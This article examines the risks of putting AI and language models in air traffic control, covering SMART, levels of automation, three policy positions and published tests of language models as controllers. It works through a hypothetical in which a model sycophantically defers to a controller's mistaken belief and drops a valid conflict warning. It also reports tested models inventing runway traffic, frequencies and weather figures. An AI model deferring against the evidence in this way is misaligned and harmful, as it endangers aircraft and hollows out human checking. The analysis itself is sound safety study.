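# Giving AI models control of air traffic and other safety-critical systems: the risks of deference and overtrust

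## What air traffic controllers do, and how much of it machines do now

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding, in the air and on the ground, and keeps them moving in an orderly way. Controllers watch the traffic on radar or through a tower window, decide what each aircraft should do next, tell its pilots by radio, and check that the aircraft does it. The task is safety-critical, meaning that a failure can cause death, injury or major damage.

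A large language model is an AI system trained on text to predict and produce language. Air traffic control seems to suit such a system in one respect, because most instructions are short standard phrases. But one wrong phrase can put two aircraft at the same height on crossing paths. Whether to give a model control of air traffic, a power grid or a nuclear plant depends partly on what the job involves and how much of it machines already do.

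### One flight, many controllers

Before an airliner leaves the gate at Dallas–Fort Worth for Reagan National Airport in Washington, a dispatcher at the airline files a flight plan, and a controller in the Dallas tower gives the pilots their route. A ground controller directs the aircraft to the runway, and another controller in the same tower clears it for take-off. Shortly afterwards the flight passes to an approach control facility, a radar room that handles climbing and descending traffic for some tens of miles around the airport, and then to an en route centre. The United States has 22 of these centres, each responsible for a large block of airspace divided into sectors, with one controller or a small team working each sector. After crossing the sectors of several centres, the flight passes to approach control for Washington, then to the airport tower, and finally to a ground controller,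 who directs it to the gate.

Controllers on either side of a sector boundary agree where and at what height each aircraft will cross it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) lists this coordination as one of six competencies that NATS, the main British air traffic provider, grades in its trainees. The others are safety, controlling, planning, communication, and "human factors", which includes resilience after a mistake. Software that does well on one of the six may not help with the others.

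### Separation, clearance and readback

Separation is the minimum distance, sideways or vertical, that controllers must keep between aircraft. On the NATS basic course, which teaches en route control, it is 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) sideways or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically, and either one is enough. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each approach each other at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they close a gap of 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds.

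Controllers therefore have to act minutes ahead, and the course teaches a stricter habit. As Carvell and colleagues describe it, a controller should try to leave the traffic in a state that stays safe even if no further instruction follows. A controller who clears an aircraft to climb through another's level, intending to stop the climb in time, breaks this habit even if no conflict results, because the radio might fail or the controller might be distracted.

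In one of their training examples, flight BAW123 needs to climb, but its path crosses that of AEU666. If AEU666 is cruising at flight level 350 (roughly 35,000 feet), the controller can let BAW123 climb to level 340, 1,000 feet below, and keep it there while the two cross. Or the controller can turn AEU666 to pass behind BAW123, and then let BAW123 climb all the way. Both solutions are safe. Which is better depends on the other traffic, fuel, and the height at which the next sector's controllers expect each flight.

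A clearance is a controller's authorisation or instruction to an aircraft. Here it might be "BAW123, climb flight level three four zero". The pilot repeats it in a readback, "Climb flight level three four zero, BAW123", which the controller must check for errors. If the pilot reads back "three five zero", the level of the other aircraft, the controller must correct the mistake at once.

Readback, in which the pilot repeats the controller's instruction, is a good check against mishearing, but it doesn't catch an instruction that was wrong to begin with. Pilots sometimes question an instruction that looks odd, though they rarely have the controller's view of the traffic.

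The control loop consists of observing, deciding, instructing and checking. A busy controller repeats it many times an hour for many aircraft at once. A machine is in the loop if its output reaches an aircraft as an instruction, whether or not a person approves it first.

### Planning, detecting and deciding

News reports about AI in air traffic control tend to run together three jobs that differ a good deal in what a mistake costs.

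Flow planning matches the number of flights to the capacity of runways and sectors, from hours to weeks ahead. A bad plan mostly causes delays, though it can also send more traffic into a sector than its controllers can comfortably handle. Conflict detection looks some minutes ahead for pairs of aircraft that will lose separation if nobody intervenes. If it misses a pair, the controller gets no warning and may or may not spot the problem unaided. Someone then has to decide what to do and issue the clearance, and a mistake at this stage directly affects an aircraft.

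Computers already do much of the work in flow planning and conflict detection, but controllers still make the decisions. Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work at NATS, report that "no systems exist that automate the decision-making process for controllers". The tools in use flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but, by their account, don't suggest how to resolve the conflicts.

That claim is slightly too sweeping for arrivals. Many large European airports use arrival managers, programs that compute a landing order and show how much time each flight should lose or gain to fit into it. This is a kind of suggestion, but the controller still has to turn "lose two minutes" into headings and speeds that keep aircraft apart. Data link sends some clearances to the cockpit as text, but the controller still decides what to clear. So the claim seems broadly right for the core of the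 job, which is choosing the instruction that resolves a conflict.

According to Carvell and colleagues, the system that comes closest to automating that choice is ARGOS, a prototype under development at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. As of January 2026 it was not in operation, and it relied on heuristics (rules of thumb written into the program) rather than recent AI methods. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than five decades. Carvell and colleagues partly blame academic researchers for the lack of progress, because they have simplified the task to suit their methods until it no longer resembles the real one.

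The Bluebird project has two agents that choose and issue instructions, though only in a simulator. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon represents each flight as a series of waypoints and heights and searches for a safe and efficient set of paths. Neither agent is a language model. Both send their instructions through a software interface, so the test doesn't cover radio phraseology, the part of the job closest to what language models are good at.

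### SMART

The most prominent AI system in American air traffic management is a planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), intended to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States, is adding SMART to a new data backbone for its national command centre. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), an announcement dated 22 June, named the software firm Air Space Intelligence as the contractor for both systems. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years.

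The FAA began limited use of an AI-supported air traffic tool on 21 September around Washington's three main airports. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA said at the launch that the tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. It proposes schedules, routes and arrival orders, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). The FAA then extended the tool to Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on 10 November announced its expansion to all 22 en route centres.

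According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The centre passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated throughout. Politico's *AI in the sky* (2026) reports that Thales and Air Space Intelligence, two of the three companies then involved in the project, said in May that the system would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions. The third company, Palantir, declined to comment.

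Some of the coverage blurs this. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, wrote that the tool was already in use "in control towers", which suggests a controller looking at AI advice while aircraft wait for the runway. The same article later explains that SMART only makes recommendations. The word "conflict" adds to the confusion. Controllers use it to mean a pair of aircraft about to come too close. When the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, spoke in the June announcement of "thousands of scheduling conflicts", he meant flights competing for the same capacity, which causes delays.

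The early results are modest. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports agency figures of 180 flights rerouted since the launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days to the November announcement, and about 30 hours saved in total. The figures measure efficiency, not safety. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation period. The FAA expanded the system nationwide less than 90 days after the launch, and the announcement did not address their questions about testing and training.

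It is unclear whether SMART contains a language model. The FAA's June announcement does not mention one, and neither do Ryan's or Pope's reports. They describe forecasting from schedules, weather and capacity data, which does not require a language model, although a developer could add one to summarise the results or answer planners' questions. Either way, SMART's record is evidence about forecasting tools that advise planners, not about language models controlling aircraft.

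### How much to hand over

"Using AI in air traffic control" can mean anything from a coloured warning on a screen to a machine that talks to pilots by itself. Automation researchers have divided this range into as many as ten levels, but four are enough to show the main differences.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Displays or predicts | Decides and acts | A warning that two flight paths will conflict |
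| Advice | Proposes an action | Adopts, changes or ignores it | A SMART reroute |
| Action subject to approval | Prepares the action and waits | Approves or rejects it | A drafted clearance that goes out when the controller presses a key |
| Action without approval | Acts | Watches, and may step in | Hawk or Falcon in the simulator |

Airlines have used software at the advice level for some years. Alaska Airlines has used Flyways, an earlier product from the company behind SMART, since 2021. In Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), an NPR report, the airline's managers say the software uses traffic, weather and wind data to propose routes, and a dispatcher chooses among them. The airline estimates that Flyways saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year.

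The step from advice to approval looks small but probably matters most. A controller who receives advice still has to work out the decision, and is likely to notice if the advice makes no sense. When the machine drafts the clearance, the easiest thing to do is press the key to approve it. If a controller approves every draft without reading it, the system operates at the bottom level of the table, whatever its designers intended. The arguments for and against moving down the table concern safety, staffing and what a machine's record can prove.

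### Deference and overtrust

Two hazards come with putting a model in the loop alongside a person.

Deference here means a model giving way to a person's judgement or wish, whether or not it should. Often it should. A controller may have heard a pilot report turbulence, or may know that a radar feed is unreliable, and a model that never gave way would also be dangerous. Deference becomes a problem when the model follows what the person wants or believes instead of the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy.

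Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and even diligent people can do it. Bret Peyton, a manager at Alaska Airlines, told NPR that the dispatchers doubted Flyways at first but accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results. That was reasonable, since the routes were good. But savings in time and fuel on ordinary days are little evidence of how a tool will perform in a rare, dangerous situation, and people who have come to trust it on ordinary days may trust it then too.

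The two can combine. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a model drafts clearances for a controller to approve. BAW123 asks for level 350. The model drafts a climb to 340 and adds a warning that AEU666 is crossing at 350. The controller remembers telling AEU666 to turn a minute ago, types that it is no longer in the way, and asks for 350. But the crew of AEU666 never heard the instruction, and the radar data still show the aircraft flying straight.

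A model that relied on the radar data would keep the warning up. A deferential one redrafts the clearance to 350 and drops the warning. The controller sees a draft with no warning, assumes the model has checked it against the traffic, and presses the key. The model has only repeated the controller's own belief, though the clearance appears to have been checked twice.

Some invented figures show how much this could increase the risk. Suppose a controller working alone with full attention issues a dangerous clearance once in 1,000, and the model would miss the danger once in 100, independently of the controller. Together they should let through one dangerous clearance in 100,000. If the model defers in half the cases where the controller is wrong, that rises to about one in 2,000. If the controller also comes to rely on the model, checks less carefully, and makes the original mistake once in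 200, about one clearance in 400 is dangerous and gets through, compared with one in 1,000 without the model.

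## Three positions on giving AI models control

Nobody knows the real values of the figures in that example, and people who argue about AI control mostly disagree about how they would come out. Their views fall roughly into three positions:

- Delegation: hand over a control task once a model's measured performance on it beats people's.
- Advice: let AI predict, warn and recommend, while a person makes every decision.
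- Exclusion: keep language models out of the control loop, even where a person approves each clearance before it goes out.

Few people hold any of these positions in a pure form. Most public statements are about "AI" in general, a term that covers both congestion forecasts and chatbots, so it takes some care to work out what a given speaker would accept.

### Delegation

Most of the people who come closest to this position are building the systems. Product Hunt's *Kunstig Aero* describes a startup that plans to reach autonomous air traffic control in stages. Its software will first show airport staff where aircraft are and what pilots and controllers are saying, then issue alerts, and eventually take control. Another startup, Enhanced Radar, refers to "AI airspace control systems that detect and prevent human errors" in Startup Launch's *Enhanced Radar*. Its current, more modest product transcribes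 millions of radio transmissions a day for airlines and airports, according to Flying's *United Airlines Ventures Backs Startup Enhanced Radar*. Both companies stand to profit from automation, and their plans are not evidence that it would be safe.

The best-known trial involves Aimee, a system from Searidge Technologies, which NATS owns. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes tests at London Heathrow and Singapore Changi. Aimee combines video from cameras around the airfield with transcripts of what pilots say, and alerts the controller when it detects a possible conflict. Andy Taylor, chief solutions officer at NATS and a former controller, says that Aimee can learn to look for "exactly the same things that a controller is looking for", such as whether an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. His quoted remarks are only about monitoring, but the article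 adds that Aimee might "someday" make the decisions itself, and that the British regulator could give it more functions once it has proved safe.

Supporters of delegation can point to the shortage of controllers. In May the FAA (2026) set a target of 12,563 fully certified controllers. In April it had about 11,000 across more than 300 facilities, roughly an eighth below that target. Another 4,000 were in training, including about 1,000 who had been fully certified elsewhere and were learning the traffic at a new facility. A new recruit can take more than two years to certify, so someone who starts now may not work traffic alone until 2029.

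Meanwhile, existing staff fill the gaps, and the controllers' union, NATCA (2025), says its members have often worked six ten-hour days a week for years at a time. Giaritelli (2026) reported in *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* that more than 400 self-identified FAA controllers told the Washington Examiner in September 2026 that the system was at breaking point. They were self-selected, but the FAA accepts that excessive overtime can cause fatigue and burnout.

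Software is attractive here because an operator can copy it. One approved system could in principle cover many sectors at once, at any hour, though it would still have to handle each facility's particular airspace, as a transferring controller does.

It isn't obvious that an autonomous system, which today would be starting from a simulator, could win approval before hiring ends the controller shortage. The FAA expects to end the shortage by recruiting 2,200, 2,300 and 2,400 people in the fiscal years 2026 to 2028, and by mid-May it was 60 percent of the way to the first target. Travel Tomorrow reports that staffing is already at its highest in six years. The plan may still fall short, because some recruits will fail the training and some older controllers will retire. The shortage is a better argument for measures that save controllers' time now. The FAA's plan includes automated shift scheduling,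 to reduce compulsory overtime, and simulator training that it says can shorten a new controller's training by up to 27 percent.

Human error is a more lasting premise, since full staffing would not eliminate it. The Week's *How AI can — and cannot — be used to help air traffic controllers* cites a New York Times investigation that described controllers drunk or asleep at work and an "exhausted and demoralized workforce". NATCA (2023) replied that federal accident investigators had not identified any of the newspaper's allegations as a contributing factor in a recent incident. That is a fair point about drinking but less reassuring about tiredness, which is hard to establish afterward.

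On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Scientific American reported, before the investigation had finished, that controllers saw warnings at least 20 seconds beforehand and tried to alert both aircraft. Supporters of delegation would say that software never tires and would have acted at once. They may be right, but a machine had already detected the danger, and the harder problem was to prevent the situation or resolve it in 20 seconds. A list of accidents also includes only the times people failed. A fair comparison between a model and controllers would have to count the conflicts controllers prevent, which don't make the news.

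Traffic growth is a separate problem, because controllers talk to one aircraft at a time on a shared radio frequency. They can split a busy sector in two, but then someone has to coordinate flights across the new boundary. Hundreds of drones and air taxis over one city would make this system unworkable. Slides on air taxis from the National Academies describe a middle stage with remote pilots, special areas where operators coordinate among themselves, and "new, safety-critical automation for airspace integration". The combination of too few controllers and too many aircraft seems to me the strongest practical reason to automate separation in at least some airspace.

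A few people on a radio can't keep hundreds of small aircraft apart, so software will have to do it. But that software would exchange flight paths as structured data rather than spoken English, so it wouldn't particularly need a language model.

The remaining premise is that refusing a safer system also causes deaths. To see when this justifies delegation, suppose for illustration, using invented figures, that controllers' errors contribute to one fatal accident every ten years, and that a good automated system would halve this rate while a bad one would double it. Over ten years, handing over control would prevent half an accident on average if the system is good and add one if it is bad. Counting only expected accidents, delegation is then worthwhile if the chance that the system is good exceeds two-thirds. If a bad system would cause ten times as many accidents as people do, that chance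 must exceed about 95 percent.

Supporters of delegation are right that waiting for certainty has drawbacks, but the case for delegation depends heavily on how severe a failure could be. Introducing a system gradually helps if its faults cause minor incidents before they cause an accident, because the operator can then withdraw it in time.

"Measured performance" also needs a test that both people and machines can take. The Bluebird project has built one by adapting the NATS trainee course for software. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the project's simulator, in which qualified controllers can watch an agent work, question it, intervene and replay what happened. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists what instructors will assess in another agent: whether it keeps aircraft separated when they don't fly exactly as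 predicted, how well it plans, how clearly it hands flights over, and whether its instructions are coherent and use standard phrases.

This is much better than a score on a simplified puzzle, but it has limits as a threshold for handing over control. Human trainees typically take five months of full-time instruction to pass the course, and passing only admits them to advanced training. Carvell and colleagues describe the course as less complex than operational control. The instructors also judge "human-likeness", which makes sense if controllers in the next sector have to anticipate what the agent will do. But they could mark down a solution that is safer than a person's because it is unfamiliar.

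### Advice

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also starts from human error but reaches the opposite conclusion. Asked in an April 2026 interview whether AI would replace controllers and manage the airspace, he said "hell no" (quoted in Travel Tomorrow). He said people make mistakes, which is why he wanted to give controllers more tools. In a September speech, he promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). He said the tools would not use "the most complicated AI", and distinguished them from the general-purpose models that have raised wider safety concerns. The rollout has not been very slow. SMART went into limited use six days after the speech, and the agency announced its nationwide expansion eight weeks after the speech.

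FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a conference in May that AI offered a chance to do "something transformational", NPR reports. He credits controllers with keeping the airspace safe by separating aircraft at every stage of a flight, but finds the planning "woefully unorganized" because no facility has the whole national picture. On this view, AI should take on the planning, which nobody can currently do properly, and leave separation to controllers.

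NATCA's published remarks are narrower. Its safety chair, John Murdock, told a pilots' union forum in 2025 that controllers did not use AI in their daily work, and that the technology was being considered for analysing and summarising operational reports (NATCA, 2025). His remarks describe the situation before SMART and are not a policy on who should issue clearances. A month later, Higgins (2025) wrote in *Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says* that most control towers already used AI to assist staff. Murdock and Higgins may count different things as AI. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, notes a broader concern about the conditions under which people and machines will work together. Liability is a difficult part of this, since a controller could be blamed for following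 bad advice or for overriding good advice.

*Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, by Pham, Ali and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, makes the fullest argument for combining people and machines. They argue that controllers contribute judgement, intuition and adaptability, while AI contributes perception, computation and "tireless attention to detail". For instance, if the AI recommends a new route to avoid turbulence, the controller may reject the route because they know of a more recent report. Because the controller and the model have different weaknesses, they should catch more errors together than either would alone, as long as the model doesn't just defer to the controller.

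Pham and colleagues want roles to shift with the situation, so that AI handles routine communication and the controller takes over in an emergency. The controller would always have the final say. They want a system dependable enough for controllers to trust "without constant oversight", but they also warn that people who rely on a machine stop paying attention and may fail to intervene in time. They also want whichever of the two is more capable to be in control at each moment. If that came to be the AI most of the time, their proposal would look a lot like delegation. They argue for keeping people in charge partly because AI struggles with planning and common sense, which was truer of the models they had in mind than it is of the strongest models of late 2026.

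The shortage of controllers also weakens the case for AI that advises them, because the understaffed facilities with the most to gain from its help have the least time to check it. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot who teaches at the Florida Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that when you depend on automation, you "lower your guard", though he praises the text link between controllers and cockpits for reducing routine work. In their October letter to the FAA, members of Congress warned that people over-rely on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had also heard that some frontline staff learned of SMART only days before its launch, or not at all.

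They also asked whether controllers could override a SMART recommendation after their local managers had accepted it. Saying that "a person decides" leaves open which person. Klawans quotes a New York Times report that controllers can heed or ignore the recommendations, but under the procedure Pope described, local managers decide whether to act on them. A controller may therefore receive a manager's decision as a settled plan, even though the manager received it as advice. This probably matters little for a schedule change, but the person who approves a clearance has to be the one who can see the traffic.

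Some of the opposition to SMART is about how it was introduced rather than about AI advice. In September, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs" (Common Dreams, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, 2026). Ten days later, he said that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). Since an explanation partly answered his objection, it was at least partly about haste and secrecy.

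### Exclusion

Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer at the University of York who works on safety-critical systems, states this position most clearly. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), he considers using generative AI, which includes language models, to control medical treatment and to turn spoken instructions into a car's movements. He writes that both "could be extremely dangerous" because they would rely on a technology with "almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software has come to depend on". He doesn't mention air traffic, but a model that turns a controller's request into a clearance would be doing much the same thing as the model in the car.

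Alexander thinks language models should stay out of safety-critical systems until there has been laboratory research and there are shared standards across industries and new methods of safety analysis. He expects this work to take a long time, but he does not ask for a permanent ban.

One reason for caution is that a language model can produce correct phraseology without having a controller's skill. "Climb flight level three five zero" and "climb flight level three four zero" are equally well formed, and a listener has to know the traffic to tell which is dangerous. When a person speaks perfect phraseology, listeners can reasonably infer some training, and a controller who is losing track of the traffic often sounds hesitant. A language model may sound just as fluent when it is wrong. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems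 for Air Traffic Control* that language models have strong general performance but that their reliability in operational control "remains unclear".

The FAA took a similar view of its own office software. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) warned employees that language models often give no indication when an answer is inaccurate. It required a person to review all generative AI output and barred staff from citing it as authority for a decision. The notice expired in March 2026, and its remark that chat systems don't reason at a human level is now outdated. The warning about unmarked errors doesn't depend on that remark, because a model can reason well and still give no sign when it is wrong.

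A second reason is that the errors are hard to foresee. Alexander describes a "jagged frontier" between what generative AI does well and what it does badly, which people find very difficult to map. A controller who can sort out six converging aircraft can almost certainly handle two, but it is less safe to assume the same of a language model. A prototype that seems to work may turn out to be unusable. Engineers normally protect a system by listing the ways it can fail and building a defence against each, which is hard when they can't predict where it will fail.

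Some aviation professionals make a rougher version of this argument about AI as a whole. Patrick Arnzen, chief executive of the flight school Thrust Flight, told Higgins that the industry should "never really give the full reins to a computer". His claim that AI can't react quickly enough is weak, since computers already predict conflicts faster than people do. His point that controllers take years to develop an instinct for the job is more persuasive, though this too is a prediction about what machines can learn. John Leahy, a former chief pilot at British Airways, told Scientific American that it was "a dangerous path" to suggest that computers could do the work better than people. Unlike Alexander, neither man gave a test result that would change his mind.

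The most important premise in the case for exclusion is that whoever wants to introduce a system into aviation must prove it is safe. CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, complains that much commercial AI lacks "the critical layer of safety assurance and engineering guarantees" that aviation takes for granted. A language model might already be safer than the average controller and still be excluded because nobody could demonstrate its safety, so people can favor exclusion without having a low opinion of the models.

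Supporters of delegation can answer that nobody has such guarantees for people either. Authorities license controllers based on examinations, supervised practice and a record of good work, and could license models the same way. This is a serious reply, but people and models differ in two ways. Aviation has about a century of experience with how people fail, and has designed its procedures around it. People also fail more or less independently. If the same model worked every sector in all 22 American en route centres, a fault triggered by one kind of storm could appear in many of them on the same afternoon.

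### Where the positions overlap

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who studies autonomous vehicles, was talking about cars, but her distinction between features that help the driver and features that take over the driving is useful here. In an interview with Physics Today, she calls blind-spot warnings and automatic braking must-haves because they work in the background. She objects to features that take over. George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot* (2023) quotes her as saying that going hands-free "basically promotes you into complacency".

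She draws the line between a safeguard that acts in an emergency and a system that does the routine work while a person watches. Her line is not between advising and acting, since automatic braking acts without waiting for approval. Aircraft already carry a safeguard of the same kind, a collision-avoidance system that instructs pilots to climb or descend without a controller's approval. Few people who say humans must always decide want to remove it.

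The table gives a rough idea of what each position would allow.

| Task | Delegation | Advice | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts congestion and proposes schedules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI warns a controller that a runway is not clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A language model drafts a clearance for a controller to approve | Yes, if tests support it | Yes, if the controller really checks it | No |
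| A program without a language model issues clearances | Once it beats people | No | Possibly, with full safety evidence |
| A language model issues clearances | Once it beats people | No | Not until someone can prove it safe |

Almost everything now in use or being tested at real airports belongs in the top two rows, where there is little disagreement in principle. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that one participant in the SMART project said it was not about "safety critical functions". It is therefore consistent to support SMART and oppose a language model that issues clearances, as Duffy appears to do.

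Researchers also combine the positions. Three of the Nanyang researchers who argue for a partnership between controllers and AI also worked on the paper in which Chang and colleagues question whether language models are reliable enough for operations. Abdulhak, Govindjee and colleagues (2024), including an FAA employee, work on language models for air traffic management and distinguish strategic planning from the tactical control of individual aircraft. Even a firm supporter of exclusion could accept a language model that summarises last month's delays, since its output never reaches a cockpit.

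Supporters of advice and supporters of exclusion disagree about whether a model should draft clearances for a controller to approve. Supporters of advice think the controller's approval keeps a person in charge. Those who favour exclusion think the model is in the control loop as soon as its words can reach an aircraft, and that the approval is only as good as the controller's check of the draft. Someone who favours exclusion because language models lack guarantees could accept automated clearances from a program that uses no language model and whose behaviour engineers can analyse, but someone who thinks a person must always decide could not.

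### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as who should be held responsible for a death and how much risk passengers should bear to reduce delays, but much of it depends on six factual questions.

1. Does a language model issue the right instructions? Delegation requires it to do better than controllers, including in rare situations. An adviser could manage with a lower standard, if its mistakes were easy to see.

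2. Does it keep to a correct judgement under pressure? A tired controller or an insistent pilot may push for the wrong clearance, and a model that gave way with nobody supervising it would pass the error straight to an aircraft.

3. Does it know when it is likely to be wrong? If a model reliably marked its doubtful cases, a controller could concentrate on those, and an autonomous system could hand them back. If it is as confident when wrong as when right, someone has to check everything.

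4. Would a supervising person catch its mistakes? The case for advice depends on this more than on anything else. If the answer is no, advice amounts to delegation without the evidence that delegation is supposed to require.

5. Could an independent system contain the mistakes that get through? A separate program that blocked any clearance leading to a loss of separation would let the model be less than perfect, and would weaken the case for exclusion. It would have to work without relying on the model's own account of the traffic.

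6. Can anyone prove that the whole arrangement is safe enough? Good answers to the other five would not settle this, because the failures that matter in air traffic control are far rarer than the errors an ordinary test can count.

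## Do language models issue the right instructions?

In the tests published so far, language models have not reliably issued the right instructions. Results range from poor to nearly perfect, depending on what information the model had. Models given only the radio conversation sounded like controllers but often gave the wrong instruction. An older model that could observe the traffic and steer it resolved almost every conflict. Neither result establishes whether control should be delegated to a model, because none of the language-model experiments described below gave human controllers the same test.

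### Playing controller on a real flight

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, transcribed the radio exchanges of a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay and had nine models play the controller. The pilot flew a Cessna from Palo Alto past San Francisco and Oakland and back, talking to several control facilities on the way. The researchers gave each model the pilot's side of 36 exchanges, one transmission at a time, and the model had to reply as whichever facility the pilot was calling.

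Six of the models were fairly small and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The other three were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model worked through the flight under five prompts (the written instructions that set up the task), with and without a transcript of another flight to imitate, and with two kinds of conversation history. Three runs of every combination produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

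A tenth model, GPT-5.5, then graded a sample of the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The replies averaged about 4.1 for both callsign handling and brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness, meaning whether the reply was the right response to that call. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but it scored only 2.86 on correctness, compared with 4.24 on callsigns. These scores somewhat overstate the models' performance, because the judge graded only the replies in each group that most resembled the real controller's.

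The models' instructions varied in quality. Late in the flight, the pilot, still in the air and third in line for the runway at Palo Alto, told the tower that this would be a full-stop landing. GPT-5.4-mini cleared the aircraft to land and got full marks. Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, told it to taxi to the run-up area, where pilots test their engines before take-off. Gemma used the right callsign and a phrase that controllers use. It may have copied the phrase from the sample transcript, where a controller at a different airport says the same words to an aircraft on the ground.

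With the sample transcript, eight of the nine models produced replies closer to the real controller's wording, but the judge's overall grade rose by only 0.036 of a point, which is indistinguishable from no change.

### How far to trust the scores

A human expert graded 180 of the same replies and scored them higher, with an average of 3.79 for correctness compared with the judge's 2.89. Neither average is directly comparable with the 2.1 above, because the judge had already rated half of the 180 replies 4 or 5. Both graders gave correctness the lowest average of the seven criteria.

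Only one expert graded the replies, with the judge's scores visible, and at least one of the expert's marks is hard to explain. When Gemma-2-9B warned a pilot about inbound runway traffic that it had made up, the judge rated the reply 1 overall, but the expert gave it 5 on every criterion, including the one for not inventing things. The judge may be too harsh on average, but these problems are a reason not to treat the expert's higher scores as the true ones.

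A more serious limitation is that the models had no radar, weather report or view of any runway. When the real pilot asked to land at Hayward, the controller advised against it because flocks of birds were on both runways, which no model could have known. A low mark for correctness therefore partly reflects missing information, and a human controller working from the transcript alone would presumably lose marks too. Ghazanfari and colleagues largely accept this. They think better prompts can bring little further improvement, and that models need live data about traffic and weather.

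Missing information is a better excuse for leaving something out than for making something up, though. At the same point in the landing, Qwen2.5-14B told the pilot to switch to a ground frequency that it had made up. Radar also isn't needed to tell that an aircraft still approaching the runway can't taxi.

The test also covered only one flight, by a small aircraft whose pilot was navigating by sight and shared the job of watching for other aircraft. This is very different from an en route sector full of airliners. The pilot's lines were scripted, so the pilot never questioned a strange instruction. A real pilot would certainly have questioned an instruction to taxi in mid-air, but might well have accepted a wrong altitude.

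The researchers conclude that current models should stay outside the control loop but could draft routine transmissions for controllers. In practice, this is close to having the models only advise controllers.

### The "Roger" loop

The five prompts ranged from a few lines to a long script. For the longer ones, the researchers had a pilot review the models' mistakes and wrote rules based on them. The extra rules didn't help. Replies averaged 0.244 under the shortest prompt and 0.159 under the longest, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the real controller's words.

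Under the longest prompt, the models drifted into answering "Roger" to calls that needed an instruction. A language model's earlier replies are part of the conversation it continues, so one bare "Roger" makes another more likely. The researchers checked this by replaying the flight with the real controller's replies in the history instead of the model's. The average score with that prompt recovered from 0.159 to 0.224, and all nine models improved.

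In one example, the pilot has just confirmed that the aircraft will stay at or below 1,400 feet, and the controller should now end the radar service and pass the flight to Hayward tower. When the conversation history contains the model's own replies, the model answers "Roger" and never hands the flight over. It hands the flight over correctly and gives the right frequency when the history contains the real controller's replies instead.

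The prompt was partly responsible, however. Its script prescribes only "Roger" for 15 kinds of call, including a readback of "at or below 1400". The model that missed the handover was following the script, and the correct reply departed from it. The researchers had deliberately made this prompt very specific to test whether a prompt could be too specific. Under the three shortest prompts, the models' own replies did not hurt their performance in this way.

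The loop is therefore weak evidence of how a sensibly instructed model would behave. But it shows how an early mistake can spread through a long conversation, and a controller's shift involves far more than 36 exchanges. It also raises the question of what a model does when its instructions are wrong, which matters just as much when a person gives them.

Correct history also led models to invent facts. Real controllers mention winds and altimeter settings, and models given examples of this began to include made-up figures in their own instructions. The average score for not inventing facts fell from 2.9 to 2.4. Pilots rely on the altimeter setting they are given, and an error of a tenth of an inch of mercury shifts the indicated height by about 100 feet.

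### Understanding an instruction

A model has to understand a clearance before it can issue or check one. Understanding is easier to test, because an instruction has a definite meaning and a model's reading of it can be marked right or wrong. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 real controller transmissions. The models had to identify the actions and the details, such as callsign, altitude, runway and any condition attached. Five controllers had labelled the correct answers.

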